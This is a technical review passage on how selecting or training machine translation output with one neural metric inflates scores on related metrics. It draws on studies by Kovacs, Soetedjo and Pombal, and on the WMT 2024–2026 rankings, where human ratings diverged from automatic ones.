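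Earlier researchers had assumed that a held-out metric could evaluate the result fairly, but nobody had tested this. The main results table from Kovacs and colleagues contains what is needed to calculate how far selection by one metric lifts another. Let $b(\cdot)$ be the average score on metric $b$. The transfer share from metric $a$ to metric $b$ is then

$$T_{a\to b}=\frac{b(\text{selected by }a)-b(\text{greedy})}{b(\text{selected by }b)-b(\text{greedy})}$$

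For example, the average scores from the 2023 version of CometKiwi-XXL are 76.8 for greedy translations, 80.8 for translations selected with xCOMET-XXL, and 85.5 for translations selected with CometKiwi-XXL itself. The gains over greedy translations are 4.0 and 8.7 points, so the share is 4.0/8.7, or 46%. The table gives this percentage for seven neural metrics. Both CometKiwi metrics in it are the 2023 versions.

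| Selected by | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | xCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XXL | CometKiwi-XL | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 100 | 42 | 25 | 25 | 18 | −14 | −14 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36 | 100 | 36 | 46 | 26 | −9 | −14 |
| xCOMET-XL | 22 | 54 | 100 | 39 | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 16 | 57 | 36 | 100 | 48 | 0 | −12 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 13 | 36 | 51 | 52 | 100 | 0 | −10 |
| COMET-22 | 19 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 100 | 16 |
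| BLEURT | 25 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 18 | 14 | 100 |

The COMET-22 column is the least precise because selecting by COMET-22 raised its own score by only 2.2 points. Rounding in the published scores could therefore move the shares in that column by up to 5 percentage points. Selecting translations by a neural metric always lowered the lexical metric scores. For example, selecting by xCOMET-XXL lowered chrF from 57.2 to 50.4.

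### Backbone, size and training data

In the xCOMET-XXL row, the change in a metric's score only loosely tracks how similar its backbone is to xCOMET-XXL's. CometKiwi-XXL has the same backbone, XLM-R XXL, and gains the most. But MetricX, which uses mT5, gains as much as xCOMET-XL, which uses a smaller XLM-R. COMET-22 uses an even smaller XLM-R, and its score falls.

Four of the metrics allow a better comparison, because they combine two designs with two backbones. xCOMET and CometKiwi differ in their inputs and training data, and each comes in an XL version and an XXL version. XLM-R XL and XLM-R XXL are separately pretrained models with similar pretraining text. The average transfer shares are:

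| What the two metrics have in common | Average share |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model but not design | 51% |
| Design but not pretrained model | 48% |
| Neither | 34% |

Each of the four metrics is the selector once and the evaluator once in every average, so one metric whose scores rise easily can't alone explain the gaps. Sharing the pretrained model adds about 17 percentage points, slightly more than sharing the design. Model size could explain some or all of that increase, though, because metrics with the same pretrained model also have the same number of parameters.

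Size does seem to matter elsewhere in the table. When MetricX, which has versions of up to 13 billion parameters, selects the translations, the share is 42% for xCOMET-XXL (10.7 billion), 25% for xCOMET-XL (3.5 billion) and −14% for COMET-22 (550 million). Training data may also explain the differences, since MetricX and xCOMET learned from MQM ratings as well as direct assessments, and COMET-22 did not. COMET-22 may also penalise wording that differs from the reference, which the larger metrics tolerate. When COMET-22 selects the translations, chrF falls only to 55.3. BLEURT, which has yet another backbone, tends to fall in the same cases as COMET-22.

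The clearest sign of a backbone effect is in the results for Igbo. When xCOMET-XXL selected translations into other African languages, MetricX scores improved substantially, with shares of 61% for Swahili, 58% for Somali and 44% for Hausa. For Igbo the share was −68%, as the MetricX score worsened from 3.73 with greedy decoding to 5.12 (lower is better). The score was 6.81 with selection by xCOMET-XL and 6.08 with CometKiwi-XXL.

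XLM-R's pretraining text includes Swahili, Somali and Hausa but not Igbo, while mT5's includes all four. The XLM-R metrics still agreed with one another to some extent on Igbo. When xCOMET-XXL selected the translations, xCOMET-XL and both 2023 CometKiwi metrics had shares of about 17%. A developer who used only those metrics would have seen a modest improvement where MetricX showed a sharp decline. AfriCOMET, the COMET variant for African languages, supports MetricX, since its scores for the xCOMET-XXL selections fell in Igbo but rose in the other three languages. There are no human ratings for Igbo, so the decline in quality is likely but unconfirmed.

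Igbo also distorts the overall averages. Without it, the share from xCOMET-XXL to MetricX rises from 36% to 55%, and the share to CometKiwi-XXL rises from 46% to 51%. So in the other 13 language pairs, a metric with a different backbone rose at least as much as one with the same backbone. In the four-metric comparison, the shares rise from 51% and 34% to 54% and 37%, so the gap between them hardly changes.

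### What the human raters found

A high transfer share could mean that the translations really improved. To find out, Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark errors under MQM in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. The same rater marked every version of a given segment, so each version was judged equally strictly. The table shows the average error scores (lower is better). The ensemble in the last column combines many metrics, and the bottom row covers all the rated segments.

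| Language pair | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX-QE | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 2.07 | 1.89 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.65 | 2.49 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | – | – | – | 0.75 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | – | – | – | 0.85 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | – | – | – | 0.78 |
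| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 | – | – | – | 1.31 |
| All | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77 | – | – | – | 1.27 |

Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. MetricX was slightly worse overall, though not significantly, and MetricX-QE, its reference-free version, was significantly worse. The raters judged 24 combinations of a single metric and a language pair, counting the African and Indian variants of COMET. Of these, 18 had more error points than greedy decoding, including six that were significantly worse, and none was significantly better.

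For those six, the next table compares the human verdict with the changes in four metrics. The signs are set so that a positive number always means an improvement over greedy decoding. The metric scores cover the whole test sets, while the raters judged a sample of them.

| Language pair and selecting metric | Human raters | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, CometKiwi-XXL | −0.74 | 0.18 | 1.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
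| Chinese–English, MetricX | −0.59 | selector | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Chinese–English, xCOMET-XXL | −0.48 | 0.78 | selector | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| English–Swahili, AfriCOMET-QE | −0.41 | 0.28 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| English–Malayalam, MetricX-QE | −0.86 | 0.28 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| English–Malayalam, IndicCOMET | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

MetricX and xCOMET-XXL showed an improvement every time they served as held-out metrics, so a developer who selected translations with one and checked them with the other would have been misled. Because the translations got worse, the apparent improvements must come from error that the metrics share. They share it even though MetricX is built on mT5 and xCOMET-XXL on XLM-R. The cause could be the rating data, the similar size of the metrics or something else.

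COMET-22 and BLEURT fell in five of the six cases, although one fall in each column is too small to be significant. But neither metric reliably matched human evaluation of the selected translations. Both rose for the Malayalam translations selected by IndicCOMET, which people thought clearly worse, and both fell for the Hindi translations selected by MetricX, which had fewer human-marked errors than the greedy ones. Their disagreement with MetricX and xCOMET was a useful sign of a possible problem, but it did not show which metrics were right.

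Selecting with metrics that correlate with quality produced no gain, perhaps partly because the greedy translation was not one of the candidates. Random sampling probably gives worse translations than greedy decoding on average, and selection has to make up that loss before it can improve on the baseline. The metrics were also poor at ranking such similar translations. Kendall's tau between MetricX and the human scores was 0.07 on the rated English–German output and 0.25 for Chinese–English.

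### A translation that was not in stock

In one example from Kovacs and colleagues, MBR decoding chose a translation with a serious error. A Chinese customer has phoned to ask whether an order has been shipped. The next sentence means roughly that the seller says it hasn't yet, and that it can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, with one minor fluency error. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL picked a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave that version ten points for accuracy errors.

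| Metric | Greedy translation | "In stock" translation | Better score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 0.659 | 0.259 | "in stock" |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.999 | 1.000 | "in stock" |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.94 | greedy |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.83 | 0.70 | greedy |
| COMET-22 | 0.74 | 0.68 | greedy |

The metrics did not split by pretrained model. CometKiwi-XXL has the same pretrained model as xCOMET-XXL but gave the mistranslation a much lower score, and MetricX and MetricX-QE also disagreed. MetricX compares a translation only with a reference, not with the Chinese source, whereas the three metrics that preferred the greedy version all use the source. But xCOMET-XXL also uses the source, and it scored every version between 0.997 and 1.000.

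COMET-22's lower score is weak evidence that it detected the error. It gave the same 0.68 to another version, "The seller said he hadn't shipped it, but could ship it that afternoon", in which the rater found no errors. The lower score may only reflect wording that was further from the reference.

### Why earlier studies found a benefit

Three earlier studies, two led by Markus Freitag and one by Christian Tomani, found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding or QE reranking to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they used different translation systems. Selection may have helped earlier systems mainly by improving fluency and style, but modern language models already write fluently. People in the earlier work rated the professional reference translations above the greedy output, whereas in the study by Kovacs and colleagues the greedy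 output had fewer error points than the references, 1.52 against 1.80.

The breakdown by error type fits this account fairly well. Compared with greedy decoding, selection by MetricX reduced errors of style, terminology and local conventions from 0.43 to 0.30 points and left fluency errors almost unchanged (0.29 and 0.30), but accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98. An older system with more fluency errors to remove might have gained more from the same trade-off.

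Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because MetricX doesn't use the source and so gives high scores to fluent inventions that appear in many of the pseudo-references. This can't be the full explanation, because translations selected with MetricX-QE, which uses the source and no pseudo-references, had even more accuracy errors (1.06 points). The researchers also wondered whether the metrics were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, but found no clear pattern by type of text.

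The new study is hard to compare with the older ones because the languages, metrics and raters changed along with the translation system. Repeating the experiment with an older, less fluent system would test the explanation directly. In the new study, only one rater marked each translation, so nobody could measure how well raters agreed. All the translations came from Gemini 1.0 Pro with one sampling method. Using 2,400 source segments reduces random error in the averages, but a weakness peculiar to that model could still have affected every comparison.

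### Selecting with several metrics

The ensemble in the human results uses rank averaging. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates, and the program keeps the one with the best average rank. With five metrics, a candidate that all of them rank third has an average of 3 and beats one that two metrics rank first and three rank fortieth, which has an average of 24.4. Because the program averages ranks, the metrics' different scales don't matter, and an inflated score from one metric has little effect if the others rank that candidate lower.

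The best-tested ensemble combined metrics whose licences permit commercial use, including MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET-22, BLEURT and lexical metrics such as chrF. It reduced the error score from human raters from 1.52 with greedy decoding to 1.27, a significant improvement (p < 0.001). Kovacs and colleagues attribute this to the metrics having different biases, and their other ensembles partly test that explanation. The table compares four ensembles with greedy decoding.

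| How the translations were selected | Human error score |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 1.52 |
| MetricX-QE keeps 32 candidates, then MBR decoding with MetricX | 1.53 |
| Rank average of commercially usable metrics | 1.27 |
| The same without lexical metrics | 1.28 |
| MetricX-QE (plus AfriCOMET-QE for African languages) keeps 32 candidates, then MBR decoding with several neural metrics | 1.27 |

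Combining metrics from different developers with different backbones improved on greedy decoding, but combining MetricX with its own reference-free version did not. This would be expected if the two MetricX versions share many errors, so that using both adds little to using one. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone, because the broader ensembles also use more metrics, trained on more varied data.

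Lexical metrics made no difference to the overall result, apparently because the neural metrics were varied enough to offset one another's errors without them. Lexical metrics may still be useful for evaluation. Adding more metrics from the COMET family did not clearly help either. An ensemble of every available metric, including xCOMET and the 2023 CometKiwi versions, scored 2.07 for English–German and 2.43 for Chinese–English, compared with 1.89 and 2.49 for the commercially usable set.

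Held-out metrics were not much better at evaluating the ensemble than they had been at evaluating single-metric selection. Averaged over the 14 language pairs, xCOMET-XXL scored the MetricX selections slightly above those of the commercially usable ensemble (85.5 against 85.2), although human raters clearly preferred the ensemble in the six pairs they rated. CometKiwi-XXL, which has the same backbone as xCOMET-XXL, ranked the ensemble higher, as the raters did, but only by 79.5 to 79.0.

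### Removing noise from the score matrix

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for MBR decoding, since each metric has to score thousands of pairs for every sentence. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried to correct the scores of a single metric instead. They sampled 256 English-to-German candidates per sentence from M2M100, a small translation model with 418 million parameters, and used five utility metrics. The table shows how much MBR decoding with 256 pseudo-references changed each score, compared with output produced without MBR decoding.

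| Utility metric | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.12 | −0.19 | 0.78 | −0.51 |
| chrF | 0.09 | 2.05 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| BLEURT | −1.38 | −0.09 | 7.36 | 2.04 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| COMET | −0.50 | 0.55 | 3.34 | 8.00 | 0.94 | 4.86 |
| BERTScore | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 1.92 | −0.12 |

Each metric rose most when it was the utility metric, though COMET selection also raised CometKiwi a good deal. The table does not support the special link between BERTScore and BLEURT that Yan and colleagues attributed to a shared pretrained model. Selection by BERTScore gave BLEURT only 13% of the gain it got from selection by BLEURT itself, while selection by COMET gave it 45%. BLEURT again resembles COMET, which is also trained on human ratings.

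The proposed remedy treats the scores $u(h_i,y_j)$ as a matrix $\mathbf M$, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. After standardising the entries, it applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. In each pattern, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The method keeps the $k$ strongest patterns and discards the rest as noise:

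$$\mathbf M=\mathbf U\boldsymbol\Sigma\mathbf V^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\hat{\mathbf M}=\mathbf U_k\boldsymbol\Sigma_k\mathbf V_k^{\top}$$

It then averages the rows of $\hat{\mathbf M}$ and picks the best candidate as usual. In effect this gives the pseudo-references unequal weights. Writing $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, the row averages are

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\hat{\mathbf M}\mathbf 1=\mathbf M\mathbf w,\qquad \mathbf w=\frac{1}{|Y|}\mathbf V_k\mathbf V_k^{\top}\mathbf 1$$

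whereas ordinary MBR decoding gives every pseudo-reference the weight $1/|Y|$.

To measure the benefit, Soetedjo and colleagues standardised the scores and averaged them across all the metrics except the utility metric. The next table shows how much this average changed relative to ordinary MBR decoding, again with 256 pseudo-references.

| Utility metric | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
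| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |
| chrF | −0.116 | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| BLEURT | 0.210 | 0.124 | 0.063 |
| COMET | 0.010 | 0.032 | −0.003 |
| BERTScore | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.060 |

The method worked best with BLEURT as the utility metric. Keeping only the strongest pattern lowered BLEURT by 1.01 and raised BLEU by 0.56, chrF by 0.21 and COMET by 0.11. With COMET as the utility metric, none of the three changes was significant. With BLEU, the average fell every time. Soetedjo and colleagues suggest that neural metrics produce a consistent main pattern that SVD can isolate, while noise and agreement are harder to separate in the scores of lexical metrics.

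Even in the best case, most of the inflation may remain. The BLEURT score was still 6.35 points higher than without MBR decoding, compared with 7.36 before the correction, and BLEU was still below its original level. One possible reason is that SVD tends to keep large biases that are the same across pseudo-references. If a metric overrates candidate $i$ by the same amount $b_i$ against every pseudo-reference, the bias adds the matrix $\mathbf b\mathbf 1^{\top}$ to the scores, which is a single pattern. This can happen when a fluent mistranslation scores well against every pseudo-reference.

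When BLEURT is the utility metric, success is measured by the average of the other metrics, which include COMET and CometKiwi. Like BLEURT, these two learned from WMT ratings, so a rise in the average could reflect a bias they share with it. Ruling this out would require human ratings of the selected translations.

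## Translation competitions scored by related metrics

Some entrants in WMT's annual translation competition have used a metric to filter their training data, tune their system or choose its translations. The organisers have often scored the entries with related metrics before people rated them. Comparing those scores with the human ratings gives some idea of how misleading the scores are outside a controlled experiment.

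### First in every language pair in 2024

In 2024, the company Unbabel entered Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, and used COMET for MBR decoding. The organisers' provisional ranking, AutoRank, averaged MetricX and CometKiwi and left out COMET. *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, a paper by José Pombal and three colleagues at Unbabel, reports that Tower still came first by automatic metrics in all eleven language pairs, but not by human judgement.

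They compared metrics with people by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which takes account of confidence as well as order. For systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value from a test of whether people prefer $i$ to $j$, and $p^m_{ij}$ the corresponding value for the metric. With $N$ systems,

$$\text{SPA}=\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

If a metric's scores show with certainty that one system beats another, the metric gets 1 for that pair when the human ratings show the same result with equal certainty, 0.5 when they favor neither system, and 0 when they show the opposite result with certainty. The table shows some results comparing Tower with three strong rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

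| Language pair | COMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| English–Spanish | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.788 |

In eight of the eleven language pairs, COMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET have the same SPA to four decimal places. Such a match would be unlikely unless all four metrics favored Tower over each rival with near certainty. Human raters also favored Tower for Czech and Russian, so its lead there was real. For the two Asian pairs in the table, the raters leaned against Tower, and chrF matched their ratings more closely than the neural metrics did. But chrF averaged only 0.456 over all eleven pairs, compared with 0.678 for COMET, so it was not more accurate in general. Although MetricX has a different backbone from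 the other three neural metrics, checking Tower with it would have changed almost nothing.

### Metric interference and filtered training data

Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference. A metric $\mathcal M$ normally scores a system's output $h(x)$ for source $x$ against reference $r$. Interference occurs when the output itself depends on a metric $\mathcal M'$:

$$\hat q=\mathcal M\big(x,\,h(x;\mathcal M'),\,r\big)$$

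Here $\mathcal M'$ can be $\mathcal M$ itself or another metric whose scores correlate with those of $\mathcal M$ for reasons other than quality. The interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect if it affects the system's weights, for example by selecting the training data.

To study the indirect kind, the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by highest score on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, each used without a reference translation. The table gives the English–Chinese results.

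| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.6 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each neural metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. Shared backbones do not explain the other scores. Filtering with MetricX raised the CometKiwi score by 4.3 points, while filtering with xCOMET, which is more closely related to CometKiwi, raised it by only 0.7. The published overlap figures imply that CometKiwi's selection shared about 4,600 sentence pairs with xCOMET's and about 4,800 with MetricX's.

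The advantage of being scored by the same metric that filtered the data was also less consistent in the other three language pairs. Filtering with CometKiwi usually produced the best scores there, even on xCOMET and MetricX. For English–German, filtering with xCOMET cut chrF from 50.8 to 39.6 and also lowered COMET and CometKiwi scores. Filtering with CometKiwi beat random sampling on most metrics, which suggests a real improvement, but determining how much of the gain was real would require human ratings.

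### Where COMET and chrF part company

To study direct interference, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations of each sentence from the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower and applied MBR decoding. Choosing with COMET raised the average English–Chinese COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. To understand these averages, they compared two changes on individual segments. The first was switching from the 7-billion-parameter Tower to the 70-billion version, both with greedy decoding, which uses no metric. The second was switching from greedy decoding to MBR decoding with COMET.

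With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction in more than 70% of segments. With MBR decoding, they did so in about 63%. In roughly a third of segments, COMET rose while chrF fell. Segments whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. A gain of that size would mean that people prefer the new system 95% of the time, according to a published conversion from COMET differences to human preferences. However, the conversion assumes that no one has optimised for COMET, and the MBR decoding here did optimise for it.

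Selecting with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF similarly, though less strongly. The researchers attribute this to the high correlation between COMET and BLEURT, 0.75 on the English–Chinese test set, and conclude that a correlated metric is a poor check. BLEURT selection changed average COMET scores only slightly, raising them by 0.1 to 0.3 points in three language pairs and lowering them by 0.2 in English–Chinese.

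The same set of correlations gives little support to the idea that metrics resemble each other mainly because of their backbones:

| Metric | Correlation with COMET |
|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.75 |
| MetricX | 0.69 |
| chrF | 0.67 |
| xCOMET | 0.62 |
| CometKiwi | 0.56 |

BLEURT, MetricX and chrF all correlate with COMET more strongly than the metrics related to it do, even though BLEURT and MetricX have different backbones and chrF has none. CometKiwi's low correlation may be because it doesn't use a reference translation. All of these correlations reflect agreement about translation quality as well as any shared blind spots.

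Because chrF, not COMET, may be wrong about some of the segments on which the two disagree, the researchers repeated the analysis with human ratings from the 2024 competition. They compared Tower and GPT-4 with the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. For a given difference in human score, COMET favoured Tower more than it favoured GPT-4. This is better evidence of inflated scores, but it comes from one optimised system and one language pair.

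### Correcting the scores with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It estimates what COMET would have scored a translation if nobody had used COMET to choose it. For Tower, it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET. The main experiment uses Tower's own greedy translations.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX).
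3. Train a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
4. Score every competing system's translations with the four metrics, and replace each COMET score with the forest's prediction.
5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems.

If COMET gives a translation 0.90 but usually gives about 0.86 to translations with similar scores on the other metrics, MintAdjust predicts about 0.86. The next table compares MintAdjust with other ways of ranking Tower. The AutoRank in the table combines the same four metrics, and its segment-level version rescales each metric's scores for individual translations before averaging.

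| Method | SPA, all pairs with Tower | SPA, pairs with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank, segment level | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The improvement over COMET is 0.0001 on all pairs and 0.0071 on pairs with strong systems. About 60% of the improvement on pairs with strong systems comes from Japanese–Chinese, where SPA rose from 0.218 to 0.266 but remained very low. On all pairs, a loss for English–Ukrainian (0.814 to 0.715) more than cancelled a gain for English–Japanese (0.548 to 0.602). Although Tower had been optimised for COMET, COMET still did slightly better than each of the other single metrics, so replacing it with a held-out metric would not have helped.

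The gain is small partly because the correction's inputs are distorted too. In the variance model used earlier, MintAdjust can remove some of COMET's own error, $E_1$, but not the shared error $S$, because $S$ is also present in the scores it predicts from. Here the other three neural metrics nearly all ranked Tower above its strong rivals with high confidence, so a prediction based on them would usually favour Tower as well.

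The choice of inputs made more difference than the correction did. With reference-based metrics only, MintAdjust reached 0.851, and the segment-level AutoRank reached 0.846 without predicting COMET. With lexical metrics only, they fell to 0.607 and 0.561. Training the forest on all the other competitors' translations raised MintAdjust's best result to 0.866. But the researchers compared these variants on the same competition data, so the best one might do worse in another year.

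### The 2025 ranking before and after human evaluation

For the next round, the organisers broadened AutoRank to five scores. Three came from the trained metrics CometKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24. The other two came from the large language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, using GEMBA, a prompt for judging translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the ranking might favour systems that used MBR decoding or QE reranking. They added that trained metrics often correlate highly with one another and that entrants might have optimised for the language-model judges as well.

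Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. The organisers used only the lexical metric chrF++ for English–Maasai, one of those 15, and for English–Bhojpuri, the exception. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed in the leading group, with no system significantly better, in only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. The table shows six other pairs, with human scores out of 100. Ranks include the human reference translation as a competitor and are given as ranges because some differences were not significant.

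| Language pair | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score | Best machine system by human score | Its human score | Its AutoRank place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 10th |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 3rd |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 2nd |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 2nd |
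| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 4th |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | Algharb | 88.4 | 4th |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system. It won ten language pairs in the separate category for smaller open systems, so the metrics had exaggerated a real strength. The smaller differences in rank are also uncertain, since raters of the English–Chinese translations agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.23).

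Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from the system's training. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA run on the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank included a smaller xCOMET and two other uses of GEMBA. xCOMET-XXL and xCOMET-XL are built on different sizes of XLM-R, but they also share developers, design and rating data. The competition included no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained on a metric that differs in only one of these respects, so the inflated rank cannot be attributed to the backbone.

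Command A allows a slightly better comparison, because people rated both the original model and CommandA-WMT, a version tuned for the competition that also used MBR decoding. In the seven language pairs where people rated both versions and AutoRank used its full set of metrics, AutoRank always ranked the tuned version higher. People ranked the tuned version clearly higher in three pairs and the original clearly higher in two, with no clear difference in the other two. For Czech–German, the tuned version had a better AutoRank than the original (2.1 versus 4.8, where 1 is best) but a lower human score (85.6 versus 86.8). Because the tuning and the decoding changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

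### Which scores went wrong

The failure in Egyptian Arabic was so large because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety, and raters gave those translations scores close to zero. Kocmi and colleagues point out that QE metrics usually receive no label for the target language and would probably miss this error. The GEMBA prompt does name the target language.

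The correlations below compare the preliminary scores with the final human scores for two language pairs. They cover the 18 systems that people rated for Egyptian Arabic and the 19 they rated for Czech, with every metric's sign set so that higher is better.

| Metric | Backbone or judge | English–Egyptian Arabic | English–Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | XLM-R XL | −0.87 | 0.28 |
| xCOMET-XL | XLM-R XL | −0.59 | 0.43 |
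| MetricX-24 | mT5 | −0.52 | 0.51 |
| GEMBA | Command A | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| GEMBA | GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

In Arabic, all three trained metrics tended to prefer the systems that people liked least. The two built on XLM-R did worst in both languages, as one would expect if XLM-R contributed to the poor results, but the gap between xCOMET and MetricX is small. The gap between trained metrics and language-model judges is much larger, but those two groups differ in backbone, size, training data and instructions, and some entrants had optimised for one group more than the other. The judges may also favour output from their own model, although GPT-4.1 gave its highest Arabic score to Gemini.

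AutoRank combined the five scores in a way that let the trained metrics prevail. For each metric, it subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile:

$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\operatorname{median}(x)}{Q_{100}(x)-Q_{25}(x)}$$

It then averaged the five values of $z_s$ and rescaled the result so that the best system had rank 1. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini by 0.80 on CometKiwi, 0.72 on xCOMET and 0.45 on MetricX, but trailed by 0.33 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and by 0.15 with Command A. On average, Shy-hunyuan-MT led by 0.30, although people gave it 3.2 points and Gemini 60.6. Rescaling protected the ranking from distortion by very bad systems, but not from an error that three of the five metrics shared.

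AutoRank also helped decide which systems people would rate. The organisers chose the best eight entries from the category for smaller open systems, then filled most of the remaining places by AutoRank. IRB-MT ranked 22nd of 37 on AutoRank for Egyptian Arabic but was included as one of those eight, and people placed it sixth among the machine systems. An equally underrated system outside that category would not have been rated by people, and its poor AutoRank place would have been its official result.

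Metrics with the same backbone did not agree unusually well on individual paragraphs. For each paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems into tenths by each metric's score and counted extreme disagreements, in which one metric put a translation near the top and another put it near the bottom. CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL, both built on XLM-R XL, had about 11,000 extreme disagreements, compared with about 10,700 for MetricX and CometKiwi and about 12,300 for MetricX and xCOMET. The two GEMBA judges, which run on different language models, had the fewest (9,600). The two XLM-R metrics also differ in whether they use a reference, which may hide some effect of the backbone.

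Interference probably extended well beyond the few systems that used a metric as a reward. Eleven of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation. The organisers supplied CometKiwi-22 scores for the training corpora so that teams could filter the data. They also used a model built on XLM-R large, which predicts translation difficulty, to choose most of the news, social media and speech texts. Comparing "optimised" with "unoptimised" entries would therefore be hard, because a system with no metric in its final training stage might still have learned from data filtered with one.

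### The 2026 round

The organisers dropped the preliminary ranking for 2026. WMT26 (2026) announced that automatic scores would no longer decide which systems people rated, except possibly to remove obviously broken ones. Raters would compare systems directly, with sampling that adapts as results come in. The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists the resulting findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Without an official automatic ranking, no system in this round could fall from first place as Shy-hunyuan-MT did.

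*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints results from the separate competition for metrics, showing how well metric scores matched human scores in eight language directions. The segment-level figure is the correlation between differences in metric score and differences in human score.

| Metric | Segment-level correlation | SPA for systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
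| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

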